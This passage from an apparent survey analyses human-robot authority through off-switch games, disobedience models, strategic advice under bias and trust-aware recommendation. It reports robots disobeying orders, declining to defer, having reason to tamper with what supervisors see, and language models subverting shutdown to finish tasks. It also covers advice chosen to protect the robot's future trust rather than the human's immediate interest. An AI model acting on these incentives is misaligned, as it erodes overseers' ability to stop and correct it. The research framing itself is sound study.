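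The break-even rate of 40% is also the probability that the action is bad. When possible gains and losses are equal and the robot thinks the action is more likely good than bad, it should wait for the human only if her error rate is lower than the probability that the action is bad. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good should stop waiting once her error rate passes 5%. Learning what she wants therefore gives the robot less reason to ask her. A robot that is certain of $U$ has nothing to gain by waiting, and does worse by waiting if she ever errs.

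The kind of error matters too. Let $e_1$ be the chance that she stops a good action and $e_2$ the chance that she allows a bad one. Waiting then yields $6 - 6e_1 - 4e_2$. If she approves everything, $e_1$ is 0 and $e_2$ is 1, so waiting yields 2, the same as if the robot had acted without asking. This formalizes Billings's worry about pilots who consent out of habit.

Under the noisily rational model, with $\kappa = 1$ and 10 units at stake, the supervisor would err about once in 22,000 choices, and $\kappa$ would have to fall to about 0.04 before she erred 40% of the time. But some people are unreliable even when the stakes are high. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, where the car should not offer the child an off switch.

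Designers could try to keep the robot asking by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In simulations, this strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The game also leaves out other ways of learning about $U$. If the robot had another way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, gather the information elsewhere and then decide for itself.

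### Whether waiting is already decision support

In the off-switch game, a robot that waits has proposed an action and left the choice to the human, which resembles decision support. Wängberg and colleagues say the game covers any situation in which an agent can defer a decision to a human.

Whether "wait" is decision support depends on what happens if the human does not respond, which the game does not specify. The robot is supposed to wait for a response, so it should do nothing without one. But the human can only press the switch or not press it, and the game assumes she is always paying attention and chooses deliberately. If not pressing counts as permission, the robot acts even when she is inattentive. "Wait" would then give her a veto at level 6 of the ten-level scale, which is supervisory control.

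The larger difference from decision support is that the robot moves first. It can act without the human, so she decides only if it has calculated that her decision is worth having. When the robot only advises Ruth, she has final authority whatever it calculates, because it cannot send the team in.

Suppose the human's error rate is 50%. The robot in the game acts and expects a payoff of 2, while an adviser, which can only propose the action, expects 1. By the robot's estimate, the human's authority lowers the team's expected payoff by 1. But if the robot has overrated the action and the true chance of success is 40%, acting yields an expected −2 and proposing yields −1, so her authority halves the expected loss even though she decides no better than chance. A calculation based on the robot's own beliefs can't reveal this benefit.

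Theorem 1 explains why a robot that could act on its own would ask the human first. A system that only advises has to ask anyway, so its difficulty is predicting what the human will do with its proposal. The off-switch game reduces that whole problem to the human's error rate.

### Orders that the robot may disobey

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, reverse the order of the moves. At each step the human orders an action, and the robot then carries out whichever action it chooses. The human and the robot share a reward whose weights only the human knows, and the robot learns about the weights from the human's orders. The researchers call this supervision, but the robot has final authority because it moves last.

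"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that the best robot obeys blindly if and only if the human is rational. A rational human always orders the best action, so the robot can rule out any reward weights under which one of her orders would have been a mistake. Her latest order is best under all the remaining weights, so the robot can't improve on it. If she sometimes errs, a robot with a sound model eventually learns what she wants from all her orders and can do better by disobeying the bad ones.

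Ruth, for example, would order the team straight into a 70% site about 3% of the time. Once the robot had learned her weights, it would deploy the armoured robot despite her order, raising her expected reward by 3.6 units each time.

In the simulations, the robot chose among 10 actions that differed in 10 features. The features and their weights were drawn at random, and a noisily rational human gave the orders. A robot with the right features in its model earned more than a blindly obedient one. It also became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best.

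When the robot's model omitted features that the human cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Irrelevant extra features were much less harmful. They made the robot more obedient than the correct model would have, but it still reached the maximum advantage eventually.

The search mission shows why omitting a value from the robot's model is so harmful. Suppose Ruth also cares about civilians, but the model contains only health and time. She orders the team to wait outside until a family has left, which delays the mission and protects no soldier. No weights on health and time make waiting the best action, so a robot that acts on its estimate of those weights will treat the order as a mistake and disobey it, however often she repeats it.

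Milli and colleagues propose a safeguard for robots that estimate the weights by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the human's orders most probable. A robot that has seen only one order should agree with that order if any weights in its model could justify it. The robot therefore always obeys the first ten orders and checks how often it would have agreed if each order were the only one it had seen. Frequent disagreement suggests that the model is missing features, so the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the safeguard when features were missing, and equally well otherwise.

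A maximum-likelihood robot can also misjudge how erratic the human is without changing how it ranks actions, because the mistake scales its estimates of all her weights by the same factor. This no longer holds if the robot starts with definite beliefs about the weights, as it did with the erratic teammate who might have been like Ruth or like Owen.

They advise aiming eventually for robots that judge when to obey, but erring on the side of obedience until then. An adviser never has to decide whether to obey, because the human makes the final choice. If the adviser's model omits the civilians, Ruth gets bad advice but can ignore it. However, the adviser also can't correct her in the 3% of cases where she slips.

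### Robot scouts that ask once

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested value learning with real people. In the study's computer game, a human commander and three robot scouts look for a safe path across a partly hidden map. The scouts can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. The researchers gave each participant a set of weights for these goals. The scouts could not see the weights and began by assuming that they were equal.

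Each scout proposed a route, and the participant accepted or rejected it. The scouts modeled her as more likely to accept routes that served her goals. Like Fisac and colleagues' pragmatic robot, they also modeled her as choosing her replies to teach them.

The analysis covered 135 students in three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposals, another also saw a brief reason for each, and the third saw a full explanation of each proposal's costs and benefits. By the end, the rank correlation between the scouts' ordering of the goals and the true one was about 0.2 with proposals only, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. If no goals tie, a correlation of 0.2 means getting 60% of the pairs in the right order and 0.5 means 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

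Acceptances and rejections alone therefore taught the scouts little. The learning method was the same in all three groups, so the explanations must have helped by changing how people replied. Brief and full explanations did not differ significantly on this measure, although full explanations did help participants judge what the scouts were trying to achieve.

Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Yuan and colleagues suggest this may be because the scouts always reached the destination in the end. The participants were also following weights that the researchers had assigned. The experiment did not establish whether better alignment improved the team's performance.

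The game falls between supervisory control and decision support. If the participant accepted a route, the scout followed it as far as the terrain allowed. If she rejected it, the scout revised its estimate of her weights and carried out a new plan without asking again. The game allowed only one proposal per round because scouts that kept proposing until she agreed would in effect have been under remote control. She could therefore block a plan but not choose its replacement, and her rejection served both as information about her weights and as permission to carry out a different plan.

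### Hearing her preferences before deciding whether to ask

The original off-switch game takes the robot's beliefs about $U$ as given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a stage in which the robot forms those beliefs. The human first sends the robot a list of preferences between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her tastes from the list and then tries a new recipe, keeps the old one or defers to her.

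The main results match the original ones. A robot that is uncertain about the human's preferences should always defer to her if she is rational. A robot that is certain of her preferences should never defer to her if she makes mistakes. When the robot is uncertain and the human makes mistakes, whether it should defer depends on how uncertain it is and how error-prone she is.

Deferring requires an extra exchange with the human. If that exchange reduces utility even slightly, a robot that is certain will not defer, even to a perfectly rational human. An uncertain robot should then defer to a rational human only when the expected benefit outweighs the loss from asking. In the example with gains and losses of 10, the robot should consult a perfect supervisor as long as asking her reduces utility by less than 4.

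Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which robots learned from 30 noisy preferences. Robots that kept only a single best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred, while robots that represented their uncertainty sometimes did. They conclude that designers should avoid models that don't represent uncertainty, and give neural networks as an example. But some neural networks do represent uncertainty, and the argument applies to any method that yields only a single estimate.

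"The Off-Switch Game" treats a robot's failure to defer as equivalent to disabling its off switch. Under supervisory control the two differ, because a robot can act without asking and still stop when someone tells it to.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a human who can't compare two options. If the system forces her to choose, she may answer differently each time. The robot will mistake this for unreliability, which weakens its reason to defer to her. The paper therefore allows her to leave options unranked.

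They also give shutdown instructions strict priority. The robot first compares actions by whether they comply with the instruction and considers the task only to break ties, so no amount of task reward can justify evading a shutdown. They were partly motivated by experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Under this rule, the human's authority to stop the robot no longer depends on her error rate, but the robot also obeys mistaken shutdown orders, including the toddler's.

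### Robots that refuse orders

A robot can refuse or question a bad order instead of obeying it or silently doing something else. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) describes a simulation in which a robot receives commands, some of them dangerous. The robot has seven possible replies: comply, refuse in one of four styles, ask for clarification or propose an alternative.

A robot that always complied caused harm on 70.2% of the risky commands. Refusing whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold cut this to about 26%, and robots trained by reinforcement learning kept it below 2%. With unfamiliar simulated users and added disturbances, the trained robots' rate of harm rose to between 8% and 11%, even though they refused far more often. One trained robot's rate of harm also rose from 1.7% to 5.0% when it could no longer ask questions or make proposals.

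They also asked 54 people to rate a robot's responses to written scenarios, such as a supervisor telling it to lift a crate too heavy for it. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused and expressed concern about harm, and 6.20 when it refused and offered a safer way.

These ratings are weak evidence that people welcome disobedience in general. Every scenario involved a clearly risky request, so nobody rated a robot that refused a sensible order. Milli and colleagues' robots do refuse such orders when their models omit something important. Most participants were aged 18 to 24 and lived in Ukraine, and the simulation's model of trust relies on the participants' answers.

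In the crate scenario, the constructive robot says it cannot lift the crate safely but could fetch a dolly. If it then waits for an answer, the supervisor has the final say on whether it fetches the dolly, but not on whether it lifts the crate.

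## Who should decide when each knows something the other does not

In the original off-switch game, the human knows what the robot's action is worth, so a robot that shares her goals loses nothing by leaving the choice to her. Real supervisors rarely know that much. Ruth may know that two of her soldiers are hurt, while the robot has the drone's data, and the right choice at the door can depend on both. Who should decide depends on what each can tell the other and whether they have the same goals.

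### Deleting files on the wrong operating system

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the off-switch game in which the human and the robot each observe only part of the situation. The robot can still act, wait for permission or switch itself off, and both still receive the same payoff.

In their main example, the robot is a software assistant and the human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained code for the job. It is either legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code yields these payoffs, and not running it yields 0:

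| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the old system. Legacy code fails harmlessly on the new one, but the files stay where they are.

Suppose the assistant always waits and says nothing about the code. On version 1.0, running unknown code yields −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0 it yields +2, so she agrees. The pair earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average.

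They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. Legacy code then runs on both systems and modern code only on version 2.0, so they earn (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does as well if the two can't talk.

The user refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. That rule suits modern code, where more is at stake, but it is the opposite of what legacy code needs. When the assistant has legacy code, asking her yields −0.5 on average, while running it unasked yields +1. The assistant therefore runs legacy code without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and they share the same goals.

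### Telling her before she decides

In the decision-support version of the example, the assistant reports which code it has, and the user decides whether to run it. She runs legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0 and refuses the other two combinations, so the pair earns (3 + 5)/4 = 2 on average. No arrangement can beat this, because the code runs exactly when the payoff is positive.

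They would also earn 2 if she told the assistant her version and let it decide. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either party can communicate everything it has observed, the other can decide alone at no loss to the team. With shared goals and full communication, the team earns the same whichever party decides.

The figure of 2 holds only if the report is truthful, the user understands it and reporting doesn't reduce the pair's payoff. If she mistakes one kind of code for the other with probability $m$, the pair earns $2 - 3.5m$. They would be better off with the silent assistant that runs legacy code unasked if she misreads more than one report in 14, or if each report reduces their payoff by more than 0.25.

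It also matters that the assistant reports what it knows instead of just recommending an action. Based on its own information, it should recommend running legacy code, which yields +1 on average. Modern code yields 0 on average, so suppose it recommends against running that. A user who always followed these recommendations would earn 0.5, less than the 1 she gets by ignoring them. If she knew how the assistant arrived at its recommendations, she could work out whether the code was legacy or modern and earn 2. To do so, she would have to do the opposite of what it recommended every time on version 2.0.

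### When knowing more means being asked less

If one party knows everything the other knows, that party can safely make the decision, even if neither knows the whole situation. Garber and colleagues prove this for both the human and the robot. The robot can always wait for the human to decide if she already knows what it has observed, and it never needs to wait if it already knows everything relevant that she has observed.

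This suggests an easy way to make robots defer more: give the human more information, or give the robot less. But either change can have the opposite effect. In a second file deletion example, there are three versions of the operating system and two types of code, all equally likely:

| Her system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

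If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, she refuses when it is "1" and agrees when it is "2". The assistant then does best by waiting every time, and the pair earns 1.

If the user can see the full version number, she can also agree on version 1.1. That is right for type B code but wrong for type A code, which works on 1.0 and fails on 1.1. The best plan is now for the assistant to run type A code without asking and wait for her only with type B. The pair earns 4/3, but the user makes only half as many decisions.

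Under decision support, the extra digit has no such side effect. The assistant reports the type of code, she still makes every decision, and seeing the full version number raises their earnings from 1 to 5/3.

Reducing the robot's information can backfire in a similar way. Garber and colleagues describe a bug-fixing assistant whose repairs always help a novice but help an expert only when the code has many bugs. If the assistant can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it acts alone only when there are many. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases, because its repairs then help even an expert on average.

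Limited communication can also reduce deference. Suppose the assistant can make three different observations but has only two messages. Its best plan may be to use them for the two rare observations where the human's knowledge matters most, and to act alone on the common one. With no messages, it might have asked the human every time, and with three, it could report every observation and always ask.

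These proofs show that such cases exist, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they arise in practice. Their model also assumes a single round, free feedback and a rational human, who even draws conclusions from being asked. In the first example, a user who knows the assistant's strategy can infer from its question that the code must be modern. If the human draws no such conclusions, the reversals with the version numbers and the bugs still occur, and extra information can also lower the team's payoff, which gives a robot a reason to tamper with what she sees.

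### An adviser that wants something slightly different

So far the human and the robot have wanted the same thing. When they don't, the human can no longer assume that the robot's reports are truthful. The standard model of this problem comes from economics. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a well-informed adviser who sends a message to someone who then chooses an action that affects them both.

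Suppose Ruth has to choose how long to spend checking a building, and the robot's scan reveals the time she would choose if she knew what it knows. Call this time $s$, measured in hours. To Ruth, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The robot gives more weight to health than she does, so it favours spending $b$ hours longer. If the team spends $y$ hours, the losses are:

$$\text{Ruth: } (y-s)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{robot: } (y-s-b)^2$$

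If Ruth believed whatever time the robot named, the robot would do best to name $s+b$. Once she realized this, she would subtract $b$, and the robot would do better by exaggerating further. Ruth therefore can't rely on the robot to report an exact time. Crawford and Sobel prove that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the adviser in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the true value.

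Take a bias of 0.1, or six minutes. The robot can say "short" if $s$ is below some boundary $x$ and "long" if it is above. Ruth then picks the middle of the interval, $x/2$ or $(1+x)/2$. At the boundary the robot must be indifferent between the two messages, so its preferred time has to lie halfway between her two responses:

$$x + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{2} + \frac{1+x}{2}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad x = \frac{1}{2} - 2b.$$

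With a bias of 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes. Ruth spends 9 minutes when the robot reports "short" and 39 when it reports "long". If the scan indicates exactly 18 minutes, the robot favours 24, which is 15 minutes from either of Ruth's times.

Ruth's expected loss is the uncertainty that remains after the message. When she knows only that $s$ lies in an interval of length $L$, her expected loss is $L^2/12$, and $s$ falls in that interval with probability $L$. Adding the two intervals gives

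$$\frac{0.3^3 + 0.7^3}{12} \approx 0.031.$$

A third message would not help. The robot is indifferent at each boundary only if every interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it, and with a bias of 0.1, three such intervals don't fit into an hour. With a bias of 0.3, or 18 minutes, even two don't fit. Ruth then learns nothing from the robot's message, so she spends 30 minutes whatever it says and expects a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

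### Letting the biased robot act

Ruth could instead let the robot choose. It uses all its information and always spends $b$ hours too long by her standards, so her loss is $b^2$. With a bias of 0.1 this is 0.01, about a third of her loss when the robot advises. With a bias of 0.3 it is 0.09, slightly more than the 0.083 she loses by deciding without the robot's information.

It is therefore better to let the better-informed party act when the misalignment is small, and to keep the choice when it is large. The switch comes at a bias of about 0.29, or 17 minutes. Below 0.25, where two messages are possible, two-message advice gives Ruth a loss of $b^2 + 1/48$, so it is always worse than letting the robot act. This is true even though she could ignore bad advice but not a bad action, because a biased robot uses everything it knows when it acts but has to keep its advice vague for her to believe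 it.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) establishes the general result that a manager should delegate to a better-informed subordinate as long as their conflict is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. If Ruth already knew the right time to within a 20-minute window, her expected loss would be about 0.009 from deciding alone and 0.01 from delegating to the robot with the six-minute bias. She should then keep the choice, even though the robot is no more biased than before.

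Dessein also finds that keeping a veto typically makes the manager worse off than delegating outright, unless the conflict is extreme. Similarly, a robot that expects a veto has reason to propose whatever its supervisor will let through, so its proposals reveal less of what it knows. The supervisor's stop button may still be worth keeping, because this kind of model assumes that only the subordinate has private information and leaves out malfunctions, which a stop button guards against. In the file deletion game, the user also has private information, and she can use it when deciding whether to veto.

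### Setting limits on the robot

Ruth can also give the robot partial control. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) gives the best arrangements for the same model. If Ruth can commit in advance, the best rule lets the robot choose any time up to a limit of $1-b$, which is 54 minutes with a bias of 0.1 and 42 minutes with a bias of 0.3. Her expected loss under this rule is $b^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}b^3$.

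If Ruth can't commit herself, a neutral go-between can still improve the advice. The robot reports to the go-between, which passes on a vaguer recommendation and sometimes makes it at random. This noise weakens the link between what the robot reports and what Ruth does, so the robot gains less by exaggerating and can reveal more. Goltsman and colleagues prove that Ruth's loss can't fall below $b(1-b)/3$ under any such scheme as long as she is free to reject the recommendation.

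| Arrangement | Ruth's loss, bias 0.1 | Ruth's loss, bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot acts freely | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Robot acts within the best limit | 0.009 | 0.054 |
| Robot sends one message, Ruth decides | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Best go-between, Ruth decides | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| Ruth decides alone | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Longer conversations also help. At a bias of 0.1, two rounds of talk work as well as the best mediator, and even at 0.3 a longer exchange can convey some information.

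Letting the robot act within a limit is the best arrangement in both columns, and it beats every form of advice until the bias reaches half an hour. Large misalignment is therefore a weaker reason for Ruth to keep the choice than it first appeared. With a bias of 0.3, she should keep the choice if the alternative is letting the robot choose freely, but she should give it up if she can impose a limit.

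The limit works only if Ruth actually gives up final authority over times below it. Suppose the robot with the six-minute bias spends 30 minutes on a building. Ruth can infer that 24 would have been right. But if she started cutting its times by six minutes, the robot would start choosing longer ones, and it would be exaggerating and she would be discounting again. Keeping final authority therefore hurts her in this case, because she can't promise not to use it.

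### Honest reports and unknown biases

All the losses from advice in this model come from the robot choosing its messages to influence Ruth. If it reported $s$, she would choose $s$ and lose nothing, however large the bias. A designer who can guarantee honest reports should therefore prefer decision support to delegation at any level of misalignment, at least when the human can understand the report and act on it. In the search mission, a robot with the wrong weights does little damage if it states the chance of a threat accurately and Ruth applies her own weights. A robot that optimizes the outcome of the mission and uses its report to achieve that outcome is more dangerous.

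Ruth also has to know how biased the robot is. Suppose she thinks the bias is 0.3 when it is really 0.1. She keeps the choice, ignores the robot's report and loses 0.083, when she would have lost 0.01 by delegating. She could also underestimate the bias and delegate when she shouldn't. If the bias is really 0.3, she loses only 0.007 more than she would by deciding alone, but if it is 0.5, she loses 0.25, which is three times as much.

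*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models a person who can either work to understand a problem or delegate it to an AI system, and shows how misjudging the system's alignment distorts that choice. In this model, if the problem is hard enough to understand, the system chooses more accurately than the person would, even though it is biased and doesn't know her personal tastes. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) also finds that a more capable but misaligned agent is sometimes a better choice than a less capable, perfectly aligned one.

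A track record may not reveal whether an AI system is aligned. In the model in *Friend or Foe* (2025), a misaligned system sends each message as often as an aligned one would, so a designer who doesn't know which kind it is can't find out by counting its recommendations. The designer's only protection is to restrict which facts the system may use.

### Is decision support just a game with one move missing?

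One could object that decision support needs no theory of its own. The off-switch games belong to a wider family called assistance games, which also includes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. If the robot loses the option to "act" but can send messages, the game looks like decision support.

This describes the rules correctly. In the file deletion game without "act", a silent assistant does best by discarding legacy code and proposing only modern code, which the user accepts on version 2.0. The pair earns 5/4, down from 7/4 with "act". If the assistant can report the type of code, they earn 2 with or without "act". A human who can substitute her own action, as Ruth can, just has more moves.

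An assistance game assumes a shared payoff. If both sides play as well as possible, taking a move away from the robot can never help, because they could have agreed not to use it. When the robot has its own weights, as in the work of Bhat and colleagues, taking away "act" can help the human. With a bias of 0.3, it cuts Ruth's loss from 0.09 to 0.083. The argument that the human should have final authority because goals conflict therefore doesn't apply in an assistance game. A common payoff also leaves out any value she might place on deciding for herself. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes choosing an adviser to consult from authorizing it to act, partly because people may be reluctant to delegate morally serious decisions and because delegation can shift accountability.

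Deleting the move also reduces the robot's power less than it seems to. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI advisers.

The objection is weakest on how the human behaves. Solving an assistance game means finding the best strategies for both players at once, so the solution includes the human's reaction to a report, whereas the designer of a real adviser has to find out how the human reacts. Suppose the user in the file deletion game ignores the assistant's report with probability $i$ and decides as if it had said nothing. The pair then earns $2 - i$ on average. If the assistant can act, it should run legacy code itself once the user ignores more than a quarter of its reports, but an assistant that can only advise doesn't have that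 option.

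## Predicting whether the human will follow the advice

An adviser's recommendation affects the mission only through what Ruth does after hearing it. The robot therefore has to predict how likely she is to follow a recommendation before it can work out the recommendation's value.

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, use two models to predict whether a human will follow a recommendation. A trust-behaviour model gives the probability that she follows it at a given level of trust, and a trust dynamics model describes how her trust changes with experience. They observed that researchers had studied how trust changes far more than how it affects behaviour.

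### What a recommendation changes

In the disuse model, a human who distrusts the robot ignores its advice and decides for herself. (Guo and colleagues compare this with a "reverse psychology" model, in which she does the opposite of what it recommends.) Bhat and colleagues combine disuse with the noisily rational human. With a probability equal to her trust, $t$, she does what the robot recommends. Otherwise she makes her own noisy choice, which may turn out to be the same action. If $q$ is the probability that she would have chosen that action anyway, then

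$$P(\text{accept}) = t + (1-t)\,q.$$

If trust is 0.67 and $q$ is 0.3, the human accepts the advice with probability 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.3, or about 77%. With no trust, she would still accept it 30% of the time.

The formula also shows how much influence the robot has. Suppose Ruth would deploy the armoured robot 30% of the time without advice. If the robot recommends deploying it, she does so 77% of the time. If the robot recommends going in, she deploys only when she ignores the advice and then chooses to deploy, which happens with probability $(1-t)q$, or 10%. The difference between these two probabilities is exactly $t$, so trust in this model is the amount by which switching the recommendation changes the probability of an action.

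Advice can greatly change what Ruth does. Without it, she goes in unprotected at a 70% site about 3% of the time. If a robot with equal weights recommends going in and her trust is 0.67, she does so 68% of the time. She has final authority in every case, but it protects her from the robot's weights only in the third of cases where she decides for herself.

The rule is crude, because the chance that she simply defers doesn't depend on how bad the advice looks to her. If the penalty for an injury were ten times as large, $q$ would fall almost to zero, but she would still go in about 67% of the time. A real soldier would probably look at the threat estimate first and reject some recommendations more often than others. There is also little evidence that trust predicts reliance as closely as the rule assumes, and the link was weak in the experiment with dermatologists.

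Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, study the reverse problem, in which a software agent receives suggestions and must estimate how reliable their source is. Their agent treats each suggestion as evidence about the situation and updates its estimate of the adviser's reliability. In a pursuit game, an agent without suggestions scored −10.7 on average. An agent that followed every suggestion from an erratic adviser scored −13.7, while one that learned how far to rely on the same adviser scored −8.0. With a much better adviser, these two agents scored −3.3 and −2.8 respectively. Because the recipients were software, the results show how a careful recipient could use advice, but not whether people use it that way. The human in the disuse model is closer to the agent that follows every suggestion, except that she follows suggestions only some of the time.

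### How trust rises and falls

The trust dynamics model that Bhat and colleagues use comes from Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. It keeps two running totals, $\alpha$ for positive experience with the robot and $\beta$ for negative experience. Trust follows a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1, and its average is

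$$t = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

A success by the robot adds a fixed amount to $\alpha$, and a failure adds a different fixed amount to $\beta$. Suppose Ruth starts with 20 units of positive experience and 10 of negative, and that a success adds 10 units while a failure adds 20:

| | Positive | Negative | Trust | Probability of accepting ($q$ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
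| After a success | 30 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| After a failure | 20 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

After one failure, the robot needs four successes in a row to bring her trust back to 0.67.

Guo and Yang designed the model to match three findings from earlier experiments: trust at one moment depends on trust the moment before, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilizes with experience. Trust stabilizes in the model because the totals of positive and negative experience keep growing. A veteran with 200 units of positive experience and 100 of negative also has trust of 0.67, but a failure lowers it only to 0.63. The robot has to track both totals because two people with equal trust today can react very differently to the same mistake.

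If the robot succeeds with a constant probability $r$, trust eventually settles at

$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s + (1-r)\,w_f},$$

where $w_s$ and $w_f$ are the amounts that a success and a failure add. With Ruth's values of 10 and 20, a robot that succeeds 80% of the time ends up with trust of 0.67, and one that succeeds 90% of the time with 0.82. Her trust stays below the robot's actual success rate because failures count double.

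Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who worked with four imperfect drones over 100 trials and rated their trust after each. The model used the first ten ratings and then one in every ten. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, found a larger error, 0.127, among 45 people who searched 100 houses in a version of the search mission. Both tests compared predicted trust with people's ratings, but did not test the rule that turns trust into acceptance.

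Among the 130 participants in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024), 91 adjusted their trust roughly as the model predicts. Another 25 were "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low, and 14 were "oscillators", whose trust fluctuated too much for the model to predict. Disbelievers are easy to predict, but identifying them is of little use to a robot giving advice, because its recommendations hardly change what they do.

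People also differ in how open they are to a robot's help before it has done anything. *Bias-aware Human Decision Modeling for Human-Robot Teams* (Challa, 2025) uses a survey taken before a simulated mission to score each participant's openness to AI assistance. It then models people's next actions from logs of what they did, including when they accepted or overrode the robot's suggestions. Prior attitude had a significant effect on tasks such as hacking a computer and finding an access code, and Challa models those tasks separately for people with high and low scores. The Beta model represents such differences only through its starting totals and the sizes of its updates.

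### What counts as good advice

The update requires a label of success or failure after every recommendation. This is simple for a drone that detects threats, because its alarm was either right or wrong. When goals conflict, as they do in the search mission, the label depends on whose priorities are used, and Bhat and colleagues use the human's. They count a recommendation as a success if, once the human knows whether a gunman was inside, the recommended action would have given her at least as high a reward as the alternative.

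For Ruth, this works much like checking whether the robot judged the threat correctly. If a gunman was inside, her penalty would have been 2 for deploying the armoured robot and 8 for going in, so advice to deploy succeeds. If the building was empty, advice to go in succeeds. Owen's penalty is always 6 for deploying and only 4 for meeting a gunman unprotected, so advice to deploy always counts as a failure with him, even when it would have saved him from being shot. With the updates in the table, three such recommendations would lower his trust from 0.67 to 0.22, so a robot that uses Ruth's weights to advise Owen can lose its influence even if it judges every threat correctly.

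### Trading today's reward for tomorrow's trust

Bhat and colleagues put these pieces together in a trust-aware Markov decision process. The state is the human's trust, which the robot tracks through the two totals, and the actions are the two possible recommendations. The reward comes from what the human then does, and the trust dynamics supply the transition probabilities. To solve it, the robot uses value iteration, which starts at the last site and works backwards. The value of a recommendation $a$ in state $s$ is

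$$Q(s,a) = E[\text{reward now}] + \gamma \, E[\text{value of the next state}],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At each site, the robot gives the recommendation with the highest value.

A short example shows how this can go against the human's immediate interests. Two sites are left, the robot has exactly Ruth's weights, and her totals are 20 and 10. The first site has a 30% chance of a threat, so deploying the armoured robot is slightly better for her (−2.0 compared with −2.4). At the second site, the robot knows that the chance of a threat is 70%. Ruth thinks it is about 14%, so on her own she would deploy only 30% of the time. (In Bhat and Shi's experiments, the robot similarly had prior information about the sites that the participants lacked.) With no discounting, the expected rewards are:

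| Recommendation at the first site | Chance that trust rises | Reward, first site | Reward, second site | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 30% | −2.05 | −3.25 | −5.30 |
| Go in | 70% | −2.32 | −2.89 | −5.21 |

The robot should recommend going in at the first site, even though it shares Ruth's weights and deploying would be better for her there. The building is empty seven times out of ten, and a recommendation to deploy would then look like a waste of time. Her trust would fall to 0.40 just before the site where her following the robot's advice matters most. Going in loses 0.27 at the first site and gains 0.35 at the second. With a discount factor below about 0.76, the later gain would not outweigh the earlier loss, and the robot would recommend deploying.

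The conflict arises because Ruth judges advice by its outcome. If she judged it by whether it was sensible given a 30% chance of a threat, advice to deploy would raise her trust and the robot could recommend the better action. Explaining the advice might therefore help if it changed how she judged it.

At the last site there is no future trust to protect, so the robot recommends whatever is best by its own weights. The 2022 version of the search mission added a bonus for each gain in trust, and this bonus shrank as the mission went on. In the example, such a bonus would give the robot another reason to recommend going in.

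### When a good plan makes bad advice

Apart from trust, nothing carries over from one site to the next in this model. In many jobs, one choice determines which choices come later, and following good advice only some of the time can then be worse than never following it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a decision maker with an adherence level $\theta$, the share of the time that she follows recommendations. The rest of the time she does what she usually does:

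$$\text{effective policy} = \theta \times \text{recommended policy} + (1-\theta) \times \text{usual policy}$$

This is the disuse rule with $\theta$ in place of trust and her usual policy in place of the noisy choice. But $\theta$ stays fixed however good or bad the advice is.

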